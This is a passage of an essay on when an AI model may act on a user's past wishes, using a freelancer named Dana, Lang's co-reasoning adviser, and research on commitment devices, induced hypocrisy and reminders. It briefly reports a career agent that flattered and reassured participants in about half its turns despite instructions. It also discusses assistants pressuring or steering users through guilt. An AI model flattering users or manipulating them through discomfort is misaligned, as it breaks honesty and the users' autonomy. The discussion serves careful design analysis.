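Economists have studied many such arrangements, which they call commitment devices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Only 28% accepted, but average savings among everyone offered the account grew by 81 percentage points more over a year than in a comparison group.

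Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested something closer to an assistant's reminder in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for individual apps. If people loosened a limit, the change took effect only the next day. Most of them set limits, though nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

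The experiment suggests that many competent adults want some protection from their later choices and will use it when they can set the terms. It doesn't prove that every limit was good.

In other experiments, people chose commitments that didn't help them. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied another savings plan in the Philippines. Customers agreed to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The plan increased savings on average, but 55% of those who signed up failed to keep to it and had to pay the penalty. John's best explanation was that they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their problems with self-control.

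In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of 1,248 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that would pay them only if they went to the gym often enough, and others that would pay only if they went less often than a set number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Some people apparently agree to a commitment because it sounds sensible or because someone has offered it. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, fewer of them wanted a contract.

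These results weaken the claim that an earlier request proves a restriction is good for the person. They don't refute the view that the request is what gives someone else permission to enforce the restriction, since people can authorise things that turn out badly for them. But they are a good reason to keep restrictions small and easy to end, and to be suspicious of a request the company prompted.

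### Dana's instruction

Suppose that in March Dana had written this:

> Until 31 December, if I ask you for an email accepting paid weekend work, show me this message and hold the email until eight the next morning. Then give it to me without arguing. If I tell you the offer will expire overnight, give me the email straight away. I can cancel this whenever I like, but cancelling takes effect the next morning.

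The trigger is a request to accept paid weekend work, which the assistant can recognise from what Dana asks. If she had written "stop me when I'm about to take on too much", the assistant would have had to judge how much was too much, and they could have disagreed, much as Dutch patients and clinicians disagree about the first signs of mania. The instruction covers one email and one night. Because it has an expiry date, it won't surprise her three years later, when she may have forgotten it.

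The way out deals with Hobbes's problem. Dana can always release herself, but she usually has to wait until the few minutes when the offer is most tempting have passed. If the delay would make her lose the project, she only has to say so. She might lie about the deadline, but then she has decided she wants the project enough to lie for it, and the assistant shouldn't investigate her. She can also write the email herself, since the assistant, unlike Ulysses' crew, can't restrain her and can only withhold its own help.

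The assistant should check Dana's instruction when she makes it. Jessica's psychiatrist postponed the drafting when Jessica was low. Dana might write her instruction at the end of a miserable Sunday, so the assistant could read it back to her a few days later and ask whether she still wants it. It shouldn't suggest a stricter version, especially if the company would profit from one.

When the offer comes in September, the assistant may show Dana her message and wait until morning. It may do this even if she says she has changed her mind, because she expected to feel that way and asked for a night to think. But it may not ask for a second night, tone down the email or tell her she is letting herself down, since she didn't authorise any of those things. If she asks for the email again at eight, the assistant should write it properly.

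The assistant also must not extend Dana's instruction to similar cases. Suppose a client offers her a project due on Monday that will probably take up her weekend, but doesn't mention working on Saturday or Sunday. In psychiatry, waiting for certainty may endanger the patient, and the law provides independent people to decide. Dana's assistant would both decide whether the instruction applies and enforce it, with nobody to check its decision. When it isn't clear that the instruction applies, the assistant should write the email.

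Someone who thinks a person's present choice should decide could still object to the overnight delay, arguing that if Dana now wants the instruction gone, it should go at once. The disagreement is real, but with terms like these it concerns one night and an email she could write herself. Forbidding such arrangements would also override the choice Dana made in March about how she wanted help.

### Why turning on memory isn't enough

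When Dana agreed to let the assistant remember her conversations, she agreed that it could store information and use it in later replies. A company might argue that this also gave the assistant permission to enforce her past wishes. But people who accept a memory feature don't thereby say which wishes the assistant should enforce, when it should do so or how they can stop it. Where memory is on by default, they may not have agreed to anything.

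People who simply leave a switch on also haven't thought about the conflict that would later arise. In the pilot that Jessica joined, completing the documents took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician. Dana's instruction would take far less time because much less is at stake, but she would still have to imagine wanting to accept a job and decide what the assistant should do about it.

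An assistant could reasonably take a broader setting, such as "help me stick to my goals", as an invitation to mention goals that seem relevant. But the setting isn't specific enough to justify a delay, because Dana couldn't have known which of her remarks the assistant would count as goals. A clause in the terms of service would justify it even less, since she probably wouldn't have read it.

The view goes too far if it also forbids the assistant to mention March without permission. A friend could bring it up without her advance consent, and so can an assistant that adds one sentence above a finished email. Prior permission matters once the assistant makes it harder for her to get what she asks for. Most users will never write an instruction like Dana's, so the assistant will usually have to give them what they ask for and can at most mention an old wish or ask about it.

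## The view that the assistant should ask what has changed

Suppose the assistant mentions Dana's old wish for free weekends, and she replies that she no longer wants them. She may have changed her mind, or she may be finding an excuse to take a tempting job. On this view, the assistant can't tell which it is from the March note or the September request, so it should ask her.

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Lang works out what such a conversation would involve. Lang imagines an AI adviser that people choose to use because they want to live up to their own values, and asks what it should do when those values seem to change.

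### An adviser with two models of its user

A generic adviser would have one set of values built in, such as Catholic teaching, and would keep recommending them no matter how much its user changed. Lang prefers a personalised adviser, partly because few people live by a single theory. It would learn what someone values by interviewing them and studying their digital trail. Lang wants both because behaviour is open to interpretation and people can be dishonest or mistaken about themselves.

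From this material the adviser builds two models. One, the "digital duplicate", represents the user as they are now. The other represents their "aspirational self", the person they wish to be. The adviser then gives the answer it predicts will most narrow the gap between the two. If a guest asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked, the answer depends on whether the guest wants to be a strict vegetarian or only wants to think harder about food. The model of the aspirational self should also include how the person wants to reach their goals, since someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through a better diet doesn't want to lose them in a month by any means available.

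For Dana, the digital duplicate might be a freelancer who often gives up her weekends, and the aspirational self might be someone who keeps them free. The adviser would suggest declining the project. But Dana may reply that this isn't who she wants to be.

In what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, the adviser can either keep to the values the user started with ("drop anchor") or adopt whatever values the user now professes ("chase the horizon"). An adviser that drops anchor could still be giving Dana advice in five years that suits the person she was in March, while one that chases the horizon will agree with every excuse she makes.

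### The vegetarian who disowns the advice

In Lang's main example, a lapsed vegetarian asks for advice, and the adviser's model of them includes a wish to give up meat again. When the adviser appeals to that wish, the user says the adviser has described somebody else. The user is denying that the model is accurate, not asking for an exception or more time. Unless the two have misunderstood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations.

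| Explanation | What has gone wrong | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Failed personalisation | The models were inaccurate or too crude | She was complaining about one client and never wanted every weekend free |
| Genuine value change | The models were accurate but are out of date | She has come to care more about this work |
| Akrasia or self-ignorance | The models are accurate, but the user denies it | She still wants her weekends, but the offer has led her to say otherwise |

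An honest user who knows their own mind can tell the assistant whether its model of them was always wrong ("I never wanted that") or is now outdated ("I no longer want that"). But a user who is giving in to temptation may say the same things, either insincerely or by mistake.

Lang gives the example of a user who wants to live as a utilitarian, doing whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. When the adviser recommends giving away a great deal of money, the user decides that utilitarianism is too demanding. They may have discovered what they really believe, or they may have turned "I find this too hard" into "nobody should have to do this" while still thinking, deep down, that they should. Lang thinks the adviser should be suspicious of this change of mind, because living up to one's values often feels intolerable at the time. But suspicion doesn't show which explanation is right, since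 people do sometimes realize they don't accept a theory when they see what it requires.

### Callard on aspiration and akrasia

To tell the cases apart, Lang turns to the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), about how people come to care about new things. Frankfurt had asked which of their desires people want to act on, but Callard is interested in values they can't yet fully appreciate.

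A traveller with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain hike and a concert. Loving mountains doesn't count against loving Beethoven, so the traveller can weigh one against the other. An aspiring vegetarian who craves a steak has a deeper conflict. The taste of meat doesn't count as a reason from the point of view she endorses, but it is an excellent reason from an older point of view that she hasn't outgrown. Callard calls this an intrinsic conflict, and thinks nobody can resolve it by weighing the reasons on each side, because they belong to different ways of seeing the choice.

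This is how Callard explains akrasia. In an interview with Marshall for the website 3:AM, she said that someone who decides that health matters more than the taste of a cookie has already taken the taste into account, so they can't count it again as their reason for eating the cookie. She concludes that they eat it for a reason that belongs to the other point of view, which their deliberation never included.

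Aspiration is the work of resolving such a conflict by learning to appreciate a value. A student who wants to love classical music may listen partly to get a good grade, and be embarrassed that the grade matters. She only half understands her reason for listening, and expects to understand it better once she has changed. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic".

Lang concludes that the adviser should normally support the point of view the user has endorsed on reflection, but should let the user challenge it. The other point of view may be the beginning of a better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for runaways, although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty. Some philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because Huck does better by acting against his judgement. An adviser that held him to his stated principles would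 have told him to hand Jim over, and would probably have treated his guilt as a sign of weakness.

Dana's case is far less dramatic, but her pleasure in the project could also be the start of something she values and can't yet defend.

Callard's theory is an awkward basis for an adviser meant to be neutral about its users' values. She told Marshall that people can't become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a form of learning and "you cannot learn what is not the case". If so, the adviser can't tell whether someone is aspiring without judging whether the new value is worth having. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, questions how narrowly Callard defines what is worth having and asks whether the band Motörhead could aspire to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. An assistant that treated time at home as a real value and weekend work as only a way to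 earn money would take sides on a similar question without telling Dana.

### Reasoning together

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which the adviser has more authority than a flatterer and less than a guardian. Lang leaves the full rules for later work but sketches several:

- If Dana held a value before, the adviser may expect her to hold it still unless something has changed.
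- Both of them have to give reasons. She explains why she thinks her values have changed, and the adviser explains why it doubts her.
- She has more to explain if the change is abrupt, important and poorly motivated, and less if it is small or has an obvious cause.
- The adviser may not veto her choice or coerce her, but it may refuse to revise its models until she has supported the change.
- If the evidence doesn't favour any explanation, it leaves the models alone and waits to learn more.

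Suppose Dana asks for the email. An assistant following these rules might write it and add below the draft, "In March you wanted to stop taking weekend work, and you've turned down three jobs since. Is this an exception, or has something changed?" Dana says she has changed her mind about weekends altogether. She refused a Saturday job only last Tuesday, so the assistant asks what is different now.

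Dana asks why the assistant wants to know. It says that it uses the March note when she asks for help with job offers, and doesn't want to rely on the note if it is out of date. Dana explains that she had wanted to be at home with her daughter, who has just joined a football team and is now out every weekend. The assistant asks, "Shall I replace the March note with what you've just told me?" She says yes and sends the email.

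If she had answered "I just have", the assistant would still have given her the email. But under Lang's rules, it could have kept assuming that Dana wanted free weekends, and it might have raised the subject again when the next offer came.

### Why should she have to explain?

Dana is a competent adult, and she doesn't owe software an account of how she spends her Saturdays. Lang replies that Dana only has to justify her belief that her values have changed, and needn't show that working at weekends is a good way to live. But Lang admits that people who explain why they gave up a value often end up defending the one that replaced it. Dana could hardly describe what she has come to love about the work without also giving reasons for doing it.

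Lang could add that the adviser has no veto, so she loses nothing by refusing to answer. That is true of this email, but not of later advice. She will still make the decisions, but an adviser that won't update its description of her until she gives an explanation it accepts will keep steering her towards free weekends.

The demand is easier to defend for the product Lang has in mind than for a general assistant, which Dana asked only for an email. Someone who signs up with an adviser to be held to their aspirations has asked for awkward questions, much as someone who hires a running coach expects to hear about missed sessions.

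She may also have no explanation to give. Thomason describes someone who starts exercising early because no other time is free, begins to wake early on other days too, and is surprised to be called a morning person. Nothing in particular happened, and the person never set out to change. Lang accepts that a user may not be able to find an answer by introspection. In that case the adviser should wait. But waiting leaves the old model in place, which favours March over September only because March came first.

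*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 20 people who had used AI journalling apps, which asked how an app should respond after misinterpreting an entry. Eleven wanted to be able to correct it easily, and six wanted it to apologise and let them decide whether to update it. Nobody chose a follow-up question. The same people liked prompts that helped them expand on an entry, so they didn't object to questions in general. The survey was very small, and a misread diary entry is closer to failed personalisation than to a change of values. Still, it suggests that people who say "that isn't me" would rather correct the system than discuss the mistake with it.

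An assistant could avoid much of the problem by keeping dated records of what Dana says she wants, rather than a single account of who she wants to be. It could record that in March she wanted to stop working weekends, and that in September she said she no longer wanted to and gave no reason. Both entries would be true. The assistant could base its advice on the later one without Dana having to persuade it, and keep the earlier one in case she asks about it.

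### Can she refute the diagnosis?

If the assistant concludes that Dana is giving in to temptation, her denial will be weak evidence against this, because people who are giving in often deny it. Lang suggests looking at how the user feels. Unease, or a sense of having betrayed one's own standards, is some evidence of akrasia, while feeling as if the old aspiration belonged to someone else is some evidence of real change. Lang says other evidence can outweigh these signs, and points out that Huck would have shown the wrong ones.

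The signs are less useful the more often they also appear in people who have really changed. Suppose that half of those who disown an old wish are lapsing, and that 70% of them feel uneasy when the assistant mentions it. If only 10% of the people who have really changed feel uneasy, unease raises the probability of a lapse from 50% to about 88% (0.35 / 0.40). But being reminded of an old promise might make almost anyone uncomfortable. If half of the people who have changed feel uneasy too, the probability rises only to 58% (0.35 / 0.60). These numbers are invented, and Lang offers no real ones, but they illustrate how easily an assistant could mistake the effect of its own reminder for a sign of weakness.

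If Dana works weekends all winter without complaint and is glad of it in the spring, a reasonable adviser should admit that the diagnosis of weak will was wrong. The assistant ought to be able to say in September what would persuade it of that, since otherwise it could explain away her contentment too. But nothing she can say before the client needs an answer would be as convincing, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that she is being weak-willed or phrase its question in a way that assumes she is.

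### Could the adviser create the values it reports?

Lang calls this the Interference Problem. People tend to trust machines too much, and a user who thinks the adviser knows them better than they know themselves may accept a false description of themselves and then change to fit it. The danger is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, are easily influenced or have few other people to talk to.

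Lang replies that all advice influences people, and that advertisers, friends and political campaigns already do so without serving anyone's own values. Users could choose how forceful they want their adviser to be. If they have no strong opinion, it should keep to factual statements in neutral language.

That default is sensible but hard to combine with co-reasoning, because an adviser that sticks to neutral facts can't also press Dana to explain her inconsistencies. The comparison with advertisers isn't very reassuring either. An advertiser tells Dana what to buy, while the adviser tells her who she wants to be and then treats her agreement as confirmation.

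Psychological experiments give some reason to take this loop seriously. In an experiment reported in *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026), 1,149 people received feedback that didn't match how they saw themselves. Some were then encouraged to reflect on it, while others were given a distracting task. Those who reflected changed their view of themselves more. Five earlier studies, with 2,422 participants in total, had found that people who reflected more also changed more.

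The experiments measured how people saw themselves shortly after getting feedback, not what they valued or whether the change lasted. But they raise a difficulty for Lang, who relies on discussion to expose the adviser's mistakes. If the assistant suggests that Dana can't say no to clients and asks her to think about it, thinking about it may make her believe it. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the suggestion was right. This is another reason for the assistant to quote her own words rather than offer a theory about her.

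Callard's work suggests another limit to what talking can achieve. Lang says that people must settle intrinsic conflicts by deciding, since deliberation can't resolve them. In Marshall's interview, Callard describes the process as more like learning than deciding. A passage from her book quoted there says that people learn to value things by taking classes, finding mentors and practising until they get it right. Dana might find out more about what free weekends mean to her by keeping the next three free than by answering questions about them.

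### When a career agent kept asking

Lang proposed co-reasoning but didn't test it on users. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues of an AI agent that helped young adults think about their careers. Participants completed four days of exercises, such as choosing a career goal and planning three steps towards it. Some did the exercises in conversation with the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while the others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national American sample, of whom 224 finished.

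In the larger study, people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful about them, than those who had filled in the form (standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.08). To find out why, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited all 17,930 turns of conversation from the two studies. Two people coded a sample, and language models that agreed well with them on most categories coded the rest.

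The form asked for each decision once. In the larger study, the agent made about ten requests for a decision to each participant, and it almost always asked again when they hesitated. Participants answered 1,145 requests, and about 15% of their answers were something other than a decision, such as "a combination of both". Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment after the agent repeated its request, but people worded those commitments less firmly than any others, at 3.8 on a five-point scale of certainty compared with about 4.3 for the rest.

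Participants who received more requests to decide reported more career doubt at the end, even after the researchers allowed for initial doubt, age and gender. The standardised association was 0.25 among 107 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.36. It was the only one of 32 such associations that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This doesn't prove that pressing people made them doubtful. The trial assigned people at random to the agent or the form, so it can show that using the agent had an effect, but it didn't randomly vary how often the agent asked for a decision. Someone who can't make up their mind will get more requests and may also end up more doubtful, whatever the agent does. The weak commitments that followed repeated requests have the same problem, because only people who had already hesitated got a second request. The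 number of repeated requests, counted separately, had no reliable link with doubt. The main association was also weaker and not statistically significant among the students, and no feature of the conversations predicted how people felt a month later.

Nepal and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation rather than a proven cause, which seems fair. Randomly assigning some people to an agent that accepted "I'm not sure" would test that explanation much better.

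The audit provides little evidence on whether co-reasoning works, because the agent hardly ever questioned what people told it. Its instructions in the larger study called for "gently challenging" questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of them were never challenged. It praised or reassured them in about half of its turns, despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a company that wanted its assistant to reason with Dana as Lang describes would still have to check the conversations for whether it did.

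Asking Dana what has changed also differs from asking her to choose, since she has already chosen. The two become more alike if the assistant keeps asking until it gets a satisfactory answer. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision only once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. In the sample conversation, the assistant asked a second question after Dana said she had changed her mind, because Lang's burden of proof required one. Dana had a good explanation, but someone without one could become less sure of a sound decision. An ordinary assistant can ask just one question, below the finished email, and should accept "I've changed my mind" as a complete answer.

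## Do reminders work by reasons or by discomfort?

Dana can ignore a single question below a finished email, but it could still change what she does, either by reminding her of a reason to decline or by making her uncomfortable about seeming inconsistent.

People who think a reminder respects Dana defend it as information she can use, so their case is strongest if reminders mostly inform. People who call it manipulation expect it to change her choice mainly by making her uncomfortable. How reminders work matters less to people who think one is acceptable only if she asked for it, since anyone who asks others to hold them to a plan can expect some discomfort.

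The two effects are hard to separate even in principle. If Dana still wants to be at home at weekends, a pang of guilt may be how she notices that the project conflicts with that wish. The discomfort is more troubling if she would feel it just as strongly after she stopped caring about being at home.

### Dissonance and induced hypocrisy

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension when two of their thoughts don't fit together, and that this tension drives them to remove the conflict, much as hunger drives them to eat. He called this tension cognitive dissonance. Elliot Aronson, another psychologist, later argued that the theory predicts behaviour best when the conflict involves people's opinion of themselves, as when someone who believes they are honest has just told a lie.

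People can get rid of dissonance in several ways. Dana could turn down the project, decide that free weekends never mattered much, or tell herself that this job doesn't count. Festinger's theory doesn't predict which she will choose, so a designer who relies on discomfort can't be sure of getting the result they want.

Around 1990 Aronson and his colleagues developed a technique, now known as induced hypocrisy, meant to change people's behavior. First, people publicly recommend something they already believe in, for example by recording a video that tells teenagers to use condoms. Then they recall times when they failed to do it themselves. Most people don't like to think of themselves as hypocrites, and the easiest way to avoid feeling like one is to start following their own advice.

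Dana's case lacks some of these elements. She told an assistant what she wanted for herself but didn't urge anyone else to do the same. When the reminder arrives, she hasn't yet accepted the project, so she has no failure to recall unless the assistant lists earlier ones. "In March you wanted to stop taking weekend work" therefore only loosely resembles the technique. The resemblance is much closer if the assistant adds "and you've accepted four weekend jobs since."

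### Eighty swimmers and their showers

Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, tested induced hypocrisy at a university swimming pool in California during a drought. An experimenter who claimed to work for the campus water conservation office stopped 80 women on their way to the showers. All of them said they were in favour of saving water. She used a random chart to decide whether to ask each woman about her showering habits, have her sign a flyer for a poster campaign, or do both. The questions included whether the woman always made her showers as short as possible. The flyer urged other people to take shorter showers and ended, "If I can do it, so can you!"

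A second experimenter was already in the shower room with a waterproof stopwatch. She didn't know what each woman had done beforehand.

| What the women did first | Average shower, in seconds | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 302 | 7 of 20 |
| Answered the questions | 248 | 14 of 20 |
| Signed the flyer | 241 or 248 (the paper gives both) | 14 of 20 |
| Answered the questions and signed the flyer | 221 | 14 of 20 |

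Women who did both took showers 81 seconds shorter than women who did neither, a statistically significant difference. Dickerson and colleagues concluded that the women who did both probably saved water because they felt hypocritical.

Their figures don't show that the combination had any special effect, though. The questions alone shortened showers by about 54 seconds, and the flyer alone by 54 to 61. If the effects had added up, women who did both would have saved at least 108 seconds, but they saved 81. The differences among the three treated groups were not statistically significant, and women in all three turned the water off equally often. With only 20 women in each group, the averages are also imprecise.

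A simpler explanation is that women used less water when anything made them think about saving it just before a shower. Dickerson and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the flyer added nothing to what the questions had already brought up, but they acknowledged they couldn't rule it out. New information can't explain the result, since a large sign in the shower room gave everyone the same advice. A reminder may work by drawing attention to something at the right moment, even if the person already knows it, which would be a fairly innocent explanation of its effect on Dana.

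An experiment on condom use, published by Jeff Stone and colleagues in 1994, provides better evidence for the effect of hypocrisy. Every participant wrote a speech in favour of using condoms. Some then recorded the speech for high school students, some recalled times when they hadn't used condoms, and some did both. Afterwards, they could all buy condoms at a large discount. According to Dickerson and colleagues, 83% of those who had done both bought some, a significantly higher share than in any other group. Thinking about condoms can't easily explain the difference, because every group had just written about them.

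### What the studies add up to

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, a meta-analysis by Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Inducing hypocrisy increased people's intentions to do what they had recommended and how often they did it.

*Consistent or inconsistent?* (Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni, 2022) quotes a correlation of 0.35 for intentions (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.46). If the groups were equal in size, the average person who went through the procedure had stronger intentions than about 77% of those who didn't.

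The true effect on Dana's behaviour would probably be smaller, partly because people often don't do what they intend. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, a meta-analysis of 47 experiments on various behaviours, found that treatments which changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36. Small studies can also exaggerate an average, because researchers are more likely to publish the ones that succeed. The figure for intentions came from 19 results with 1,127 participants, or about 59 per result. Including unpublished studies reduces this bias, but the team may still have missed some failures.

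Priolo and colleagues also found signs that recalling failures can have an effect without the public recommendation. So an assistant that listed Dana's recent weekend jobs might influence her even if she had never recommended free weekends to anyone.

The technique can also backfire. *The Hypocrisy Trap* (Hallsworth, 2025) describes an experiment in which shoppers in Paris signed a poster against plastic bags. Those who also had to recall using plastic bags took more of them at the checkout. People sometimes resent cruder appeals. In an earlier study that Dickerson and colleagues describe, some students responded to prominent signs urging short showers by sabotaging the signs and taking very long showers.

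Hallsworth recommends raising inconsistencies privately and supportively, because the technique seems to work when people feel guilt and backfire when they feel shame. So even a company that cares only about results has a reason not to tell Dana she should be embarrassed. Hallsworth also suggests choosing recent failures, so that people can't reply that they were a different person then. This may work, but Dana may have changed since March, and a reminder worded to make that harder to say would deprive her of a good reply.

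The effect may also fade quickly. In Vietnam, children who had watched a video about sugar and recorded a summary of it for other schools were less likely to choose sweetened milk. When they spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire before choosing, the video had less influence. An assistant can show Dana her earlier words seconds before she sends an email, when a short-lived effect would be strongest, but she might feel differently about the project an hour later.

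### Is the discomfort doing the work?

If discomfort explains why the technique works, people who have just recalled their failures should feel worse, and those who feel worse should change more. The evidence for both is mixed. Priolo and colleagues couldn't reach a conclusion about discomfort because too few studies had measured it.

In *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, Bran and Vaidis (2020) asked 102 French students to write in favour of protecting the environment. Half then recalled harmful things they had done in the past month, while the others recalled helpful ones. Students who recalled harm felt slightly less pleasure and slightly more agitation on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference but could easily have missed a smaller one. Among the students who recalled harm, those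 who listed more harmful things felt worse.

Bosone and colleagues produced discomfort, but it didn't change what people planned to do. Their 221 participants read about carbon emissions, and some then reported how often they had failed to do things such as eating less meat. On a five-point scale, these people rated their negative feelings at 2.66 on average, against 1.93 for those who had only read the text. Both groups had the same average intention to change, 5.39 out of 7. Those who had recalled failures were more inclined to say that change was unnecessary. They seem to have dealt with the discomfort by persuading themselves that they didn't need to meet the standard, as Dana might if the assistant made her feel guilty. However, this was a weaker version of the technique, because participants hadn't recommended anything to anyone.

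People in a third group in the same study recalled their successes, and were more likely than the other groups to feel they had done enough. If an assistant encouraged Dana by reminding her of the three weekend jobs she had turned down, she might feel she had earned an exception.

A different kind of dissonance arises when people write essays arguing for something they don't believe. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2018) reports two small experiments in which people who reported more negative emotions about writing such an essay changed their opinions less. This could be evidence against discomfort as the cause, or people who had already changed their minds might have felt better as a result. The experiments measured feelings only once, after the essay, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

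Psychologists also disagree about what the discomfort would be about. *Hypocrisy, dissonance and the self-regulation processes that improve health* (2011) attributes the effect to a threat to people's sense of their own integrity. *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2022) sets out a more recent theory, which attributes the effect to the gap people see between their behaviour and what others do or approve of. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five experiments with 774 people that support this theory. Participants who believed more strongly in the social norm responded more to the procedure.

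If the newer theory is right, reminders of purely personal wishes may be weaker than the experiments suggest. The experiments were about saving water and using condoms, which most people approve of, but Dana's friends may have no opinion about whether she works on Saturdays. Mentioning that most people in her profession keep their weekends free would add social pressure to a reminder, but the reminder would then rely less on what she had said herself.

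### A large replication fails

Doubts about dissonance research have grown since a large attempt to repeat one of its standard experiments. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Many of them wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some of these writers that they were free to refuse and told the others to begin. According to the theory, people who know they can refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they write, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the position they defended.

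The reminder made people feel freer to refuse, with an average rating of 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those who got only the instruction. But the two groups' opinions didn't differ significantly afterwards. People who had argued against their own view became more favourable to the policy than people who had written about something else. Dissonance could explain that, but so could having just spent several minutes thinking of arguments for the policy.

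In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply to critics, some of whom thought that people in the low-choice group had felt too free for a fair test. They answer that earlier studies with similar ratings of freedom had reported the expected effect. They don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. More worrying, the 104 earlier experiments of this type that they reviewed averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had a preregistered plan. An experiment would need about 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

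The failure doesn't apply directly to induced hypocrisy, in which people argue for what they already believe. But the two techniques rely on the same theory, and the shower experiment also had small groups, with 20 women in each. The hypocrisy studies are still reasonable evidence that such reminders can change behaviour, but much weaker evidence that discomfort is the reason.

### Asking a question can be enough

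Simply asking people what they plan to do may also change their behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. That would put the average person who answered the question above about 59% of those who weren't asked. The real effect may be smaller because the analysis covered only published tests.

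Researchers have several explanations. The question might:

- bring an existing attitude to mind;
- get people to imagine the behaviour, which makes it seem more likely or easier to carry out;
- make them aware of a gap between what they do and what they think they should do, which creates dissonance.

Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these. They couldn't measure dissonance directly, so they had people rate how uncomfortable participants in each study would probably have felt. Individual studies also conflict. In one, an exercise that normally reduces dissonance weakened the effect, as dissonance theory predicts. In another, people who cared more about being consistent didn't respond more strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

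The effect was larger for socially desirable and easy behaviours, and among students. A question can also make people less likely to do something they dislike. If Dana already regrets her old wish, asking whether she plans to keep her weekends free might make her more determined to accept.

An assistant that asks Dana what has changed can influence her even if it expresses no opinion. Asking "Do you still want to keep your weekends free?" could make her more likely to keep them free, and so could asking about her weekends every Friday without ever quoting her past statements. A company therefore can't assume that a question is neutral, though questions are still easier to defend than induced hypocrisy because they don't require her to dwell on her failures.

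### Getting people to describe the gap themselves

Motivational interviewing is a gentler way for counsellors to bring up a conflict between people's values and their behaviour. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, originally for people with drinking problems. The counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons for change and gives little advice. With Dana, a counsellor might first ask what she hoped free weekends would give her, repeat her answer back to check it, and then ask how the new project would fit with that. If she mentioned a reason to decline, the counsellor would invite her to say more. If she defended the project, the counsellor wouldn't argue, because people who feel pushed tend to defend what they are already doing.

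Miller's first account of motivational interviewing, in 1983, drew on cognitive dissonance. Miller and Rollnick later preferred the term "discrepancy" for the gap between what people are doing and what they value. The new term doesn't remove the discomfort, but the method differs importantly from induced hypocrisy because Dana would describe any conflict herself, and might say there isn't one. A quotation from March would instead give her one side of the conflict.

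The method still steers people, and its founders have had to answer the charge that it is manipulative. In *Ten Things That Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (2009), they deny that it is a way of tricking people into changing, and argue that it can't create motivation that isn't already there. In their textbook, they advise against using the method to steer someone when the practitioner has both a personal stake in the result and power over that person. They also recommend neutrality when no choice is clearly better, as when someone is deciding whether to donate a kidney.

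The claim that the method only draws out existing motives isn't very reassuring, because Dana has motives on both sides and a counsellor who asks her to elaborate only on her reasons to decline will strengthen those. The textbook's limits on the method are more useful. An assistant should be neutral on choices like whether to work a particular weekend, so if it asks what she would lose by accepting, it should also ask what attracts her to the project. A company that sells a burnout course has a stake in her answer and shouldn't use the method to steer her at all.

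### When a machine does the quoting

Most of these findings come from experiments in which people dealt with other people or filled in questionnaires. Samuel Cox, Yi-Chieh Lee and Wei Tsang Ooi (2023) tested something closer to Dana's assistant in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*. Over three weeks, 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing. The chatbot quoted some people's remarks from earlier sessions word for word. For others, it paraphrased their remarks or didn't mention them.

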